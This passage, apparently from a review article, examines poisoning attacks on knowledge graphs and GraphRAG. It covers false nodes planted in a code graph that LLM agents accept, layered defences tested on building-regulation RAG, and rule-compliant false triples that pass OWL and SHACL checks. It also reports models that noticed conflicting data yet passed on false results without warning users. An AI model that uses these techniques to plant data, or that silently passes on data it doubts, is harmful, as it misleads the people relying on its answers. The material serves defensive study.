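A larger gap is the lack of a human baseline. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that a security analyst reading the same rows might believe them too, in which case the problem would lie in the data and not be specific to AI. The models had little reason to reject the rows. The question included an instruction to use the graph, they had no other source, and nothing in their training could contradict a claim about a private program. GPT-5.2 was in a similar position when Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked it about fictional drugs, and it followed the graph then too.

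### What lowers the acceptance rate

The wording of the question made a great difference. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the program's security instead of a yes or no, far fewer answers accepted the false claim. The quality of the fake mattered too. This table shows acceptance rates for the three models that took both tests, all using the graph tool:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
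|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question, competent fake | 3.3% | 6.9% | 55.2% |
| Yes/no question, crude fake | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes/no question, basic fake | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Yes/no question, competent fake | 100% (80% strict) | 100% | 100% |
| Yes/no question, expert fake | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute the low rates for open-ended questions to hedging. When asked for an analysis, the models discussed the evidence without committing to a verdict, so the low rates don't mean that they noticed the attack. An analysis that mentions the planted function as one of the program's safeguards could still mislead its reader. The researchers consider yes/no questions the most common kind agents face, but give no usage figures to support this.

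A crude fake has a suspicious name. A basic one has a reasonable name but a detail that doesn't fit, such as the wrong type of file. A competent fake follows the company's naming conventions and mentions OWASP, and an expert one also refers to code reviews, penetration tests and audits. Acceptance jumps between basic and competent, and an attacker who can already query the graph could probably make that step easily by copying the style of its genuine nodes. The paper labels all its figures for the four levels as strict, but its 100% for Sonnet on the competent fake conflicts with the 80% it reports elsewhere.

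Supporting records can also make a model more likely to accept a false claim. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the data as text, it never accepted the claim from one planted node alone. It accepted the claim in 53% of trials when two more nodes referred to a code review and a penetration test, and in 80% with five nodes in all.

The models mostly resisted obviously dangerous content. In one scenario, the planted nodes presented insecure code as the company's recommended pattern, such as code that skips checking a website's security certificate. Three models, tested ten times each, accepted this in 0% to 20% of trials. They recognised the code as bad practice whatever the graph contained, so they were relying on general knowledge, not checking where the data came from. That knowledge does not help them detect a false statement about one private function. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested only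 software and leave biomedical graphs to future work.

### Text in a message and results from a tool

Testers often paste the false data into the user's message, which is simpler than setting up a tool but makes some vulnerable models look safe. GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim in none of 30 trials when the data was pasted into the message, and in all 30 when it came from the tool.

Contrary to what Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not less sceptical of data from a tool. They ran 160 more trials on this model, varying how the data arrived and its format. Sonnet accepted the claim in all 80 trials with the data in the user's message, and in all 40 where the tool returned JSON, a standard structured format. When the tool returned plain text, acceptance ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the other settings.

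The effect seems to depend on the kind of tool as well. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models wrong results from a program that runs calculations. The models adopted 40.2% of the wrong results when the tool supplied them and 1.8% when the user did. With falsified web search results, the rates were almost the same, 75.4% and 77.4%.

### Read-only access

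Giving the agents' tools read-only access to the graph stops anyone from writing to it through them, whichever model the agents use. A session without write permission cannot create or alter a node, so the researchers did not need trials to show this. The restriction usually takes one change to the database connection and never rejects a true fact.

The restriction does not stop an attacker who poisons the data before the company loads it, uses an administrator's account or plants documents.

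Some systems also need agents to write to the graph. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, describe shared memories in which several agents, tools or users add to one graph. They show that checking who wrote each record can miss an attacker who adds only links, because the links change which genuine records an agent receives.

When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues later inspected the company's system again, all the conditions that made the attack possible remained, and the graph had grown to about 42.3 million nodes. They also assessed four other code platforms from public documentation, without attacking them, and rated Sourcegraph, a code search platform, used with its assistant Cody as the most exposed.

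The researchers argue that ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does not distinguish false data that an agent reads while working from false data in training. However, the ATLAS entry *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers the first kind, including false or misleading information that an agent's tools retrieve.

### A second, independent source

The most promising defence that relies on the model gives it something to compare the graph with. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added a tool that searched the program's source code, where the invented function did not exist. They ran ten trials on each of three models:

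| Model | Valid trials | Accepted the graph's claim | Reported the conflict or rejected the claim | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

With the graph alone, all three had accepted the claim every time. The samples are small, and the search result was as clear as possible because the function was not there. Real searches are often less clear, for example when a function has been renamed or is in another repository.

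An attacker could respond by planting a matching file in the source code. That is much harder than writing to the graph, because changes to a company's code normally go through review and leave a record of who made them.

The choice of second source matters. When other company records merely lacked any trace of the safety function, the agents explained the gap away, for instance by saying that developers don't log every change as a work item. That explanation is plausible because a function can exist without a work item, but it would not account for missing source code, which every function must have.

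In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) show how heavily an agent's second attempt at a question depends on the data it receives. They gave agents false results about small tables while leaving the tables correct. In one experiment, agents worked on 24 tasks, either reviewing their first answer or starting again. The agents got 95 of 96 answers right when the second attempt returned correct data, and none right when it returned false data for everything the question depended on. An agent that queries a poisoned graph again also gets false data, because the planted node is still there.

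Access to code also protected agents in a study of hacking exercises. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, added forged write-ups to a collection of 8,651 documents on software weaknesses. In one exercise, the agent retrieved the forgery but rejected it because the code it was examining contradicted the claim. In another, the agent adopted a false claim about an outside component that it could not inspect. When the researchers supplied the forgery without a competing document, models from three companies adopted its claim in all 23 runs.

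### Warnings, general doubt and graph history

An easier approach is to warn the model in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried increasingly forceful warnings to verify every tool result and treat outside data as possibly compromised, but they report no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the warnings in their reasoning but still accepted the false data.

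They next challenged each model after its first answer. In the generic version, a second message asked the model to reconsider whether any of its data might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doubted the planted data in all 30 trials, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. The challenge made the models more suspicious, but each doubted genuine data exactly as often, so an operator could not use these doubts to identify the planted data.

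A specific challenge, which named the planted function and suggested that an attacker might have inserted it, did much better. With the graph tool, Sonnet withdrew its answer in 96.7% of trials, and the other two models withdrew theirs in every trial. But a defender can write such a challenge only if they already suspect the right node. The researchers also warn that the tool returned the same data whatever the query, which the models may have noticed once the challenge suggested tampering. They report no results for a genuine function, so a model that abandons any function it is told might be fake would score just as well.

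Keeping a history of the graph helped expose fabricated nodes. When a model could see that the safety function was missing from an earlier snapshot, it identified the node as recent and flagged it as suspicious. But developers add genuine functions to a busy code graph all the time, and these would look just as new. History did not help with edited properties, which were still accepted in 88 of 89 cases.

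Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by checking whether a change in the graph has a matching change in the source code. If a property is changed to mark a function as fixed, developers should have edited that function at about the same time. This check would cover the edited properties that history alone misses, but they have not tested it.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The researchers tried to include GPT-5.4 in a set of trials with pasted text, but it returned errors every time.

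The closest later evidence comes from web search. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Scorpius) planted a plausible wrong answer in search results and tested four more recent models on 90 factual questions. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted answer 52.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 49.2% and Grok 4.6 48.9%. These rates are about half of those in the code graph, but the questions were about public facts, which the models had often learned in training. The models switched to the planted answer even on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

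Warnings had a small effect in this study. Instructing six other models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations. For search, telling them to compare results with what they already knew lowered adoption slightly more, to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points when the results were correct. Models can carry out both of these instructions, but in the code graph, a model with one tool and no knowledge of the program had no way to follow an instruction to verify.

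Some models also noticed the problem but passed on the false result anyway. In runs where two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time, but they almost never warned the user. An operator with access to this reasoning could search it for such doubts, which would catch some false data that the models don't flag in their final answers.

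Better models may reject more of the false claims that general knowledge can refute. In the hacking exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some forged claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, though both accepted others. Newer models are still likely to accept forged claims about a company's private code, because they have no more information about that code than older models unless they can read it.

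## A layered defence tested on building regulations

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested most of their defences one at a time, but an operator would probably combine several. Yingyan He tested three defences in every combination in a November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*. The system under attack uses LightRAG to answer questions about UK building regulations, and most of the answers are numbers that a program can check.

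The collection held two official documents, which LightRAG split into 850 chunks. A DeepSeek language model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from them and also wrote the system's answers. Yingyan He wrote 150 questions, 93 of them about life safety requirements such as the minimum width of an escape stair. For each question, the attacker tried to replace the correct value with a false one. The system answered every question three times because the DeepSeek service has no setting to reduce random variation.

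Yingyan He registered the hypotheses, tests and thresholds on 4 October 2026, before the first attack. The registration was the author's own document, protected by a cryptographic hash, and 16 dated amendments followed.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack succeeds only if the answer contains none of the correct values, contains the attacker's value and is not a refusal. Suppose the guarding at the edge of a roof must be 1,100 mm high and the attacker plants a height of 1,000 mm. The strict rule would score these invented answers as follows:

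| Answer | Successful attack? | Correct value missing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 mm | No | No |
| 1,000 mm | Yes | Yes |
| 900 mm | No | Yes |
| 1,100 mm in the old edition, now 1,000 mm | No | No |
| The system cannot confirm the height | No | Yes |

A refusal counts as a failed attack because the attacker did not get the particular false answer they wanted. This is the usual convention, but it means a system that refuses every question gets a perfect score.

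In three test cases, Yingyan He planted a forged notice claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed one value, a trick similar to KEPo's. All 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule, so a builder following any of them would have used the wrong number. None counted as a successful attack, because each also gave the old value, and the scoring program marked 10 as fully correct.

A looser scoring rule can instead count too many attacks as successful. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared two defences for ordinary RAG, TrustRAG and KeywordAgg, on 100 questions. When every answer that mentioned the attacker's claim counted as a success, the attack succeeded 46 times against TrustRAG and 42 times against KeywordAgg. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the counts were 7 and 20, which reversed the ranking. Some of TrustRAG's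 answers had mentioned the false claim only to reject it.

### Attacks through the text and the graph

The first attack follows PoisonedRAG, with the false value stated in the style of the regulations. Yingyan He attacked half of the questions at a time.

| Passages per question | Attack success, first half | Attack success, second half | Attack success, all questions | Correct value missing, all questions |
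|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 37.1% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.1% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 24.2% | 61.1% |

For the registered test, a question counted as a success if at least two of its three answers met the strict rule. At five passages, 33 of the 150 questions (22%) were successes. Another 24 had one answer with the attacker's value, and 93 had none.

The extra passages helped the attack by raising the poisoned share of an answer's references from about 22% with one passage to 42% with five. They did not make retrieval more likely, since the system already cited the poisoned passage every time when there was only one.

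Users could not have spotted the false answers by how confident the model sounded. In a later run with five passages per question, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It gave 134 of its answers to targeted questions the top rating, and only 11.9% of those were correct.

The second attack adapts GRAGPoison. It finds an entity, such as hot water, that appears in two parts of the regulations and plants a false claim about where a rule applies. Yingyan He predicted that this would succeed more often than the text attack with the same limit of five passages per question. It succeeded on 22 questions, while the text attack succeeded on 33. Seven questions counted as failures because the method could not produce poison for them.

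This result contradicts the prediction but does not establish that the text attack is stronger. Only the text attack succeeded on twenty questions, and only the graph attack succeeded on nine. A difference that large in favour of the text attack would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the registered plan required less than 1% because it corrected for seven tests.

Both rates are far below the 89.2% that GRAGPoison reached on general-knowledge questions in its original tests, which counted any wrong answer as a success. The closest equivalent here is the share of answers that lacked the correct value, about 51% for the graph attack. Yingyan He also left out GRAGPoison's claim that the false fact is more recent, to keep the attack separate from the forged amendments. That claim was, on average, the most effective part of GRAGPoison's wording.

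The comparison also does not isolate the graph's effect. Both attacks add ordinary documents, and LightRAG stores their text as chunks and extracts relations from it. The text attack added more new relations to the graph (7,186) than the graph attack did (6,416). In a later run that searched only the chunks, the text attack still lowered accuracy on 75 targeted questions from 91.5% to 70.7% of the answers given. Text poisoning therefore works without the graph, but the run differed too much from the main experiment to show whether the graph makes the attack more or less effective.

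### Three layers in eight combinations

The first layer filters by provenance. It gives each retrieved chunk a score and passes the highest-scoring chunks to the model:

score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × oddness

Similarity measures how closely the chunk matches the question. Trust is 2 if the chunk's file is on a list of approved documents and its hash matches the list, and −1 if the chunk cannot be traced to the list. Oddness is higher for near-duplicates and for chunks that only one of the system's search methods finds. The weights α, β and γ were fixed in advance.

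The second layer compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 values from the official text and removes any relation that contradicts the table. The third uses a small language model to classify each sentence of the finished answer as supported, contradicted or left unsettled by the cited evidence. If any sentence lacks support or conflicts with the evidence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to check the original document.

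Yingyan He tested all eight combinations on the graph attack's poisoned index, using 72 targeted questions and 78 untargeted ones. In the table's column for correct answers to targeted questions, a refusal counts as wrong. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the untargeted questions.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
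|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Value table | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer checking | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance and value table | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance and answer checking | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Value table and answer checking | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

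The registered target was an attack success rate of no more than 7.9%, half the rate without a defence. Every combination met it except the value table on its own.

### Defending by refusing

Two of the defences stopped every attack. But all four combinations with answer checking refused between 69% and 80% of the targeted questions, and their clean accuracy was 58 to 74 percentage points lower than with no defence. With all three layers on, the system answered 16.7% of the targeted questions correctly, compared with 42.1% for the poisoned system with no defence.

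Leaving refusals out of the calculation hides the problem again. The full defence was right in 82% of its answers to targeted questions, but it answered in only 44 of 216 attempts.

In the registered run, the checker never reported a contradiction. Every refusal happened because it could not confirm a sentence, partly because LightRAG cites whole files and the checker therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A checker that received the exact passage would probably refuse less often.

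The other problem is that a poisoned passage does support the false answer, and better citations would not solve this. Without the provenance filter, 115 wrong answers passed the checker, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The checker's average confidence in those answers was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for correct ones.

The value table made no measurable difference. It covers only about half of the questions, and the graph attack mostly planted false claims about where a rule applies, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers. The layer also removes relations but leaves the poisoned chunks in place.

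Testing each layer separately would have given a poor idea of how they work together. On its own, the provenance filter raised the share of targeted questions answered correctly by 43.5 percentage points. When answer checking was also on, the filter raised it by only 14.8 points, because the checker withheld many answers that the filter had made correct.

Dahal and Xiong recommend recording four answers to every question, one for each combination of poison present or absent and defence on or off. The answers recorded without the poison and with the defence on would quickly show whether the defence works by making the system refuse to answer.

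### What the provenance filter costs

Turning on the provenance filter left accuracy unchanged in the registered test on the clean index. To pass, the statistical lower limit on the change in accuracy had to be a loss of no more than 5 points. It was a loss of 4.64 points, so the filter passed by a margin smaller than one question.

The filter had an advantage in this test. Every document in the clean index was on the approved list, so every chunk had the same trust score and only the oddness score could change the chunks' order. In the registered setup, the oddness score compared ordinary text search with the graph search that starts from entities. Accuracy fell by 32 points in a variant that used the search by relations and themes instead, so an operator could do serious damage with what looks like a minor technical choice.

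A harder case is a genuine document that nobody has added to the list yet. Yingyan He wrote 20 questions that depend on a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance.

| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the system | 3 of 20 |
| In the system but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the system and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

The filter should have blocked the unlisted amendment, but the system answered almost every question about it. Chunks getting through the filter did not cause this.

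### Text that reaches the model through the graph

LightRAG merges descriptions of the same entity or relation from different chunks. If the official guidance and a forged notice give different heights for roof guarding, the merged description may include both without recording which document each came from. The provenance filter removes the forged notice's chunk from the results, but the merged description still goes to the model.

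To confirm this, Yingyan He recorded what the model received for 16 of the amendment questions. The amendment's distinctive wording appeared in the entity or relation descriptions for 14 of them and never in the chunks.

Planted claims reached the model by the same route. With the provenance filter alone, five answers still gave the attacker's value, and none of them cited a planted passage. Yingyan He examined two such questions from a later run and recorded the model's input three times for each. In all six recordings, the false claim appeared in the descriptions but not in the chunks. None of the three layers checks these descriptions, so the filter is weaker than the 2.3% attack success rate suggests, particularly against an attacker who writes text meant to survive extraction.

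Yingyan He tested attacks tailored to each of the three layers, but none was designed for the descriptions, and none did better than the original attack. With the full defence in place, the filter blocked every planted chunk, so the test provided little evidence of how well the other two layers would work against a determined attacker.

Merged descriptions also make it hard to remove a document later found to be false. Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, deleted 10% of the 11,402 documents in a LightRAG index. The system had to rewrite every description those documents had contributed to, which took 2,187 calls to a language model and 3.7 hours. Allu's own system, which keeps a separate description for each passage, made the same deletion in 14 seconds with no model calls. The resulting graph was identical to one built without those documents. Separate descriptions would also let a provenance filter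 drop the ones from unlisted sources, though Allu did not test poisoning.

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured a similar problem in medicine, using a graph built from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. For 32.2% of searches, the top ten results included something the language model would not produce without the retracted papers. Deleting the facts extracted directly from those papers lowered that share only to 28.0%, because the links and summaries derived from them remained.

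Choudhary then had the model record its sources whenever it created an item. The share fell to 0.4% when Choudhary used these records to remove derived links and deleted every summary that drew on a retracted paper. The records for whole summaries were unreliable, but records for each sentence correctly predicted which sentences would survive the retractions, so an operator could delete only the affected sentences.

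Sources for every sentence would still not stop the link-only attacks that Fei and colleagues describe, which can also affect GraphRAG's local search.

Yingyan He recommends checking documents against the approved list before indexing them, which would keep unlisted text out of the descriptions as well as the chunks. But until someone approved the new amendment, the system would presumably answer about 3 of the 20 questions correctly instead of 16. An approved list is easier to maintain for building regulations, which come from one government, than for medicine. If the list for a biomedical graph included everything in PubMed, a forged abstract would be accepted as soon as PubMed listed it.

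### One system and two documents

All these results come from one version of LightRAG, one DeepSeek model and one small English collection. Yingyan He also built indexes of 70 and 192 documents but ran none of the main attacks or defences on them. A larger collection might contain more genuine text to compete with the poison, or more unlisted material for the filter to block by mistake.

Yingyan He tested the defences only against the graph attack, although the registered plan included a test against the text attack, which had succeeded on more questions. Small differences between combinations of defences may be due to chance, because the undefended system's accuracy on targeted questions varied from 38.9% to 47.2% between repeats. The large losses from answer checking appeared again in two later runs.

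## Why planted facts pass consistency checks

Yingyan He's value table compared numbers in the graph with an official text. Most facts in a large graph have no such text, so maintainers rely on consistency checks, which test whether a triple obeys the graph's rules and fits with its other triples. Sharma and colleagues note that a triple can be incorrect because it breaks the rules or because its claim is wrong. Consistency checks detect only broken rules, so a planted fact can pass them if it is wrong but breaks none.

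### What maintainers check

The rules for a medical graph might cover:

- Types: the subject of "treats" must be a drug and the object a disease.
- Disjoint classes: nothing can be both a drug and a disease.
- Single values: a drug has only one year of first approval.
- Direction: if a drug treats a disease, the disease does not treat the drug.
- Contradictory pairs: a drug cannot treat a disease in which doctors should avoid it.
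- Required fields: every drug needs a name, and every treatment link needs a source.

Maintainers can also turn a rule into a quality score. *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?* (2025) does this for rules about single values and direction by comparing the number of violations with the number of subjects that use the relation.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes two languages for such rules. One is the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which describes what classes and relations mean. A program called a reasoner uses this description to derive new facts. For example, if every antiviral is a drug and Pexatril is an antiviral, the reasoner adds that Pexatril is a drug. It reports an error only if the facts and the description cannot all be true together.

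SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, describes what the data should look like, and a program called a validator lists everything that doesn't conform. In an example from the latest draft of the standard, W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a person can have at most one social security number, in a fixed format, and can work only for something the data label as a company. The rules can also forbid any property they don't list.

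OWL and SHACL handle a type error differently. Suppose that under an OWL rule, anything that treats something is a drug, and an attacker adds (Marlow fever, treats, Brenitol). The OWL reasoner accepts the triple and concludes that Marlow fever is a drug. It finds a contradiction only if another rule makes drugs and diseases disjoint. A SHACL validator with the equivalent rule reports an error either way, because the data list Marlow fever as a disease and not as a drug.

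If a drug can have only one manufacturer and the graph lists two, an OWL reasoner infers that both names refer to the same company, unless it also has a statement that they are different companies. A SHACL validator instead reports that the drug has too many manufacturers.

Many operators use both a reasoner and a validator. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt, 2026) explains that the usual method is to run the reasoner first and then validate the enlarged graph. This prevents some false alarms. For example, if every person needs a name and a student has only a "student name", the reasoner can infer that a student name is a name before the validator checks for one. But the same order can hide the reversed triple, because the reasoner adds that Marlow fever is a drug and the validator then finds a subject of the right type. Operators who use both tools therefore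 also need the disjointness rule.

### Four candidate triples

Suppose the graph already states that Brenitol treats Hask syndrome, that doctors should avoid it in Selk disease, and that regulators first approved it in 2019. An attacker tries to add four triples:

| Candidate triple | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (Marlow fever, treats, Brenitol) | Caught | A disease cannot be the subject of "treats" |
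| (Brenitol, treats, Selk disease) | Caught if the rule exists | The graph lists the drug as unsafe in this disease |
| (Brenitol, first approved in, 2011) | Caught | The drug already has a year of first approval |
| (Brenitol, treats, Marlow fever) | Passes | Nothing in the graph conflicts with it |

A consistency check catches the triple about Selk disease only if someone has written a rule connecting the two relations. Without one, the software processes "treats" and "unsafe in" as unrelated labels.

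The check on the approval year shows that 2011 and 2019 cannot both be right, but not which is wrong. Deleting either makes the graph valid again. A repair program that keeps the newest value would delete the true year and leave the attacker's. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) measures a repair's accuracy separately from validity because several repairs can satisfy the rules and the correct one is not always the smallest.

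The false triple that lists Brenitol as a treatment for Marlow fever passes consistency checks because its entities have the right types, its relation runs in the right direction, and no existing value conflicts with it. If the rules require a source, the attacker can supply a forged abstract. This triple is also the one that an attacker promoting Brenitol would most want to plant.

### A missing fact is not a denied fact

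Under OWL's open-world assumption, a fact absent from the graph is unknown rather than false. Before the attack, the graph contains no information on whether Brenitol treats Marlow fever, so the planted triple adds a claim without contradicting an existing one.

A set of facts is consistent if they could all be true at once. For example, the rest of the graph could be true whether or not Brenitol treats Marlow fever. A consistency check can reject only claims that are impossible under the graph's rules, and most false medical claims are possible under those rules.

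SHACL is stricter about missing data. It can flag a drug that has no name, but only if the rules require one. No sensible rule would require a graph to list every disease that a drug does not treat.

An operator could instead make the closed-world assumption and treat every absent fact as false. That would block the planted triple, but also every new discovery. Link prediction would be pointless too, because all its candidates are absent from the graph.

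A stored negative fact, such as a failed trial of Brenitol in Marlow fever, would help if a rule made it conflict with "treats", but someone has to run the trial and record the failure. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) notes that knowledge graphs are generally poor at representing negative information. Disjointness rules supply some, but only about which classes a thing can't belong to.

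A consistency check can find a broken rule without establishing whether a stated fact is false. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person whose entry names a spouse, while the spouse's entry does not name the person. Either the second link is missing or the first is false, and a program cannot determine which from the graph.

A type check accepts any "treats" triple that links a drug to a disease, even a false one. The graph that Yang and colleagues attacked with Scorpius has 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases, so the check accepts about 88.6 million such triples, few of which can be true. It rules out the other 97.5% of ordered pairs of nodes, but these are pairs such as two genes, which would not help someone promoting a drug.

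### Attacks designed to satisfy the rules

*MaSS* describes an attack on embedding models that requires no access to their internals. The attacker plants a path of triples that leads the model to infer a chosen false fact. An algorithm searches for the most effective path, but the planted triples must make sense semantically and the model must still perform normally on other queries.

Because of the second limit, an operator who runs the usual accuracy test after the attack would see little or no change.

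The attack worked against six embedding models. According to the theory behind it, success depends on how plausible the triples along the path are. If that is right, choosing plausible triples makes the attack more likely to succeed as well as harder to detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues also planted two-step paths and had little success, but they were trying to push true facts down the ranking.

### False facts planted by a graph's owner

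*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests plausible false facts on a much larger scale, as a defence against theft. Its system, AURA, lets a company plant false facts in its own graph so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. Every node and link carries an encrypted tag that marks it as true or false. A thief cannot read the tags, but the company's own system has the key and removes the false items before they reach the language model.

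AURA chooses the false facts in three steps:

1. It finds a small set of nodes such that every link in the graph touches at least one of them. This is known as a vertex cover.
2. It generates candidates for each of these nodes. A link prediction model proposes false links, such as (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese). A language model invents similar nodes, and each one gets a copy of the original node's links. For example, a film called "Sinking of the Lusitania" gets James Cameron as its director.
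3. It adds each candidate in turn, measures how much the meaning of the system's answers changes, and keeps the candidate with the largest effect.

On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the false facts made 94.7% of GPT-4o's previously correct answers wrong. The results for three other language models and three other sets of questions were all between 94% and 96%.

In MetaQA, Wang and colleagues planted 252,145 false triples in a graph of 134,741 real ones, so about 65% of the resulting graph was false, although they say AURA needs only a small number of false facts. The total is so high partly because each invented node copies all the links of a real one. A graph's owner can add that many, but an outside attacker could hardly do so unnoticed.

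The test system also retrieved everything around the relevant node instead of a short list, so it retrieved at least one false item for every question. Even then, 56.6% of the wrong answers included the correct fact alongside a false one. In 24.7%, the answer was entirely wrong, and in 18.7% the model declined to answer.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find and remove the false triples as a thief might:

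| Method | False triples found |
|---|---|
| Looking for nodes with unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Looking for triples that do not fit their surroundings | 3.3% |
| Combining both kinds of evidence | 5.5% |
| Removing triples that TransE scores as implausible | 19.8% |

The researchers trained TransE on the clean graph, which a thief would not have. Even with this advantage, removing the triples it flagged lowered the share of spoiled answers only to 82.3%. They do not report how many of the removed triples were true.

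These low detection rates may not apply to a small attack. Statistical detectors flag what is unusual, and in this graph false triples outnumbered true ones by almost two to one. A hundred planted facts among millions of true ones might stand out more, or they might be harder to find because they are rare.

Wang and colleagues did not test OWL or SHACL rules, which would have caught some of the false facts. For example, a rule allowing only one release year per film would flag their film with two, 1997 and 2005. But rules like this would not flag a false second director, since films can have several, or an invented film with only one release year.

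### How much the rules limit an attacker

Type rules do little to hinder most attackers. Scorpius and ROAR both discard candidates of the wrong type in advance and still find effective ones. Zhao and colleagues used only existing entities and relations to lower the risk of detection. Their planted facts therefore contain no unfamiliar names for a validator to flag, though they may still break type rules.

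Some attacks do depend on breaking consistency rules. In a medical graph, a type check would often block reversed decoys, the most effective kind, and force the attacker to use a weaker method.

Requiring false facts to look plausible, as well as be valid, can restrict an attacker more. Scorpius's concealing score sometimes makes it skip the link that would help the drug most. AURA gives a rough idea of how much damage an attacker gives up this way. When Wang and colleagues picked plausible false facts at random instead of choosing the most damaging ones, the harm was 10% to 15% lower. Most plausible false facts must therefore have done almost as much damage as the most damaging ones, at least when there were so many of them.

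When a language model reads the facts directly, plausibility makes an attack stronger, as it did with the fake nodes in the code graph.

### What stricter rules cost

More rules would catch more planted facts, but they would also reject true ones. For example, PrimeKG correctly lists fondaparinux as a treatment for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, but it also lists the doubtful contraindication that Du and colleagues found. A rule against contradictory pairs would therefore flag the true fact.

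Wikidata shows the same problem on a large scale. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about 6 million violations of its type rules, many of them by valid facts. One such fact is that *The Mask* is a notable work of Max, whose type in Wikidata is "individual animal". The rule for "notable work" listed humans and animal actors, but not the broader class of individual animals.

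Peng and colleagues used language models to simplify Wikidata's classes, revised the type rules to match, and removed every fact that still broke them. This left about 420 million of 450 million facts, a loss of 7%. The cleaned graph did about as well as the original on most of the tasks tested, so the loss may not matter much for general use. But they removed facts with missing or incorrect types without checking how many were true. Losing one true link could matter a great deal for a rare disease with three known treatments.

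Other projects have made similar sacrifices. YAGO 4, a graph built from Wikidata, is provably consistent, but *Machine Knowledge* (2020) reports that its builders had to leave out about 30 million entities and kept 60 million. *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which declares most top-level classes disjoint but allows overlap between places and organisations, and between products and creative works. It also leaves out the top-level classes for medical and biochemical entities as too specialised, so its rules would be of limited use for a medical graph.

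Filtering can remove most of the triples in a medical graph. *MELODI Presto*, a search tool for SemMedDB, keeps only certain types of entity and drops vague relations such as "part of", which reduced 103,284,300 triples to 8,295,443. The aim was to keep triples useful for studying causes, not to find false ones, so a planted claim about what a drug does could easily remain.

However strict the rules on types and classes become, (Brenitol, treats, Marlow fever) satisfies them.

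### Honest errors in real graphs

Even a planted fact that breaks a rule may go unnoticed, because real graphs already contain so many violations. Wikidata divides its rules into mandatory, normal and suggested. Shenoy and colleagues measured how often statements broke the rule on the subject's type, and how many of the statements editors had deleted over the years had broken it.

| Status of the rule | Current statements that break it | Deleted statements that had broken it |
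|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 0.08% | 33% |
| Normal | 0.76% | 15% |
| Suggested | 20.29% | 40% |

The normal rules cover by far the most statements, so their 0.76% violation rate amounts to 3.58 million violations. Some of these come from outdated rules. For example, the relation "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke the type rule. In 28 of them, the subject was a vein, and the relation correctly gave the direction of blood flow.

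Type checks alone seem to miss most of the statements that editors delete. Under the normal rules, 85% of deleted statements had the right type of subject. Not all of these were false, since editors also delete duplicates and statements in the wrong format.

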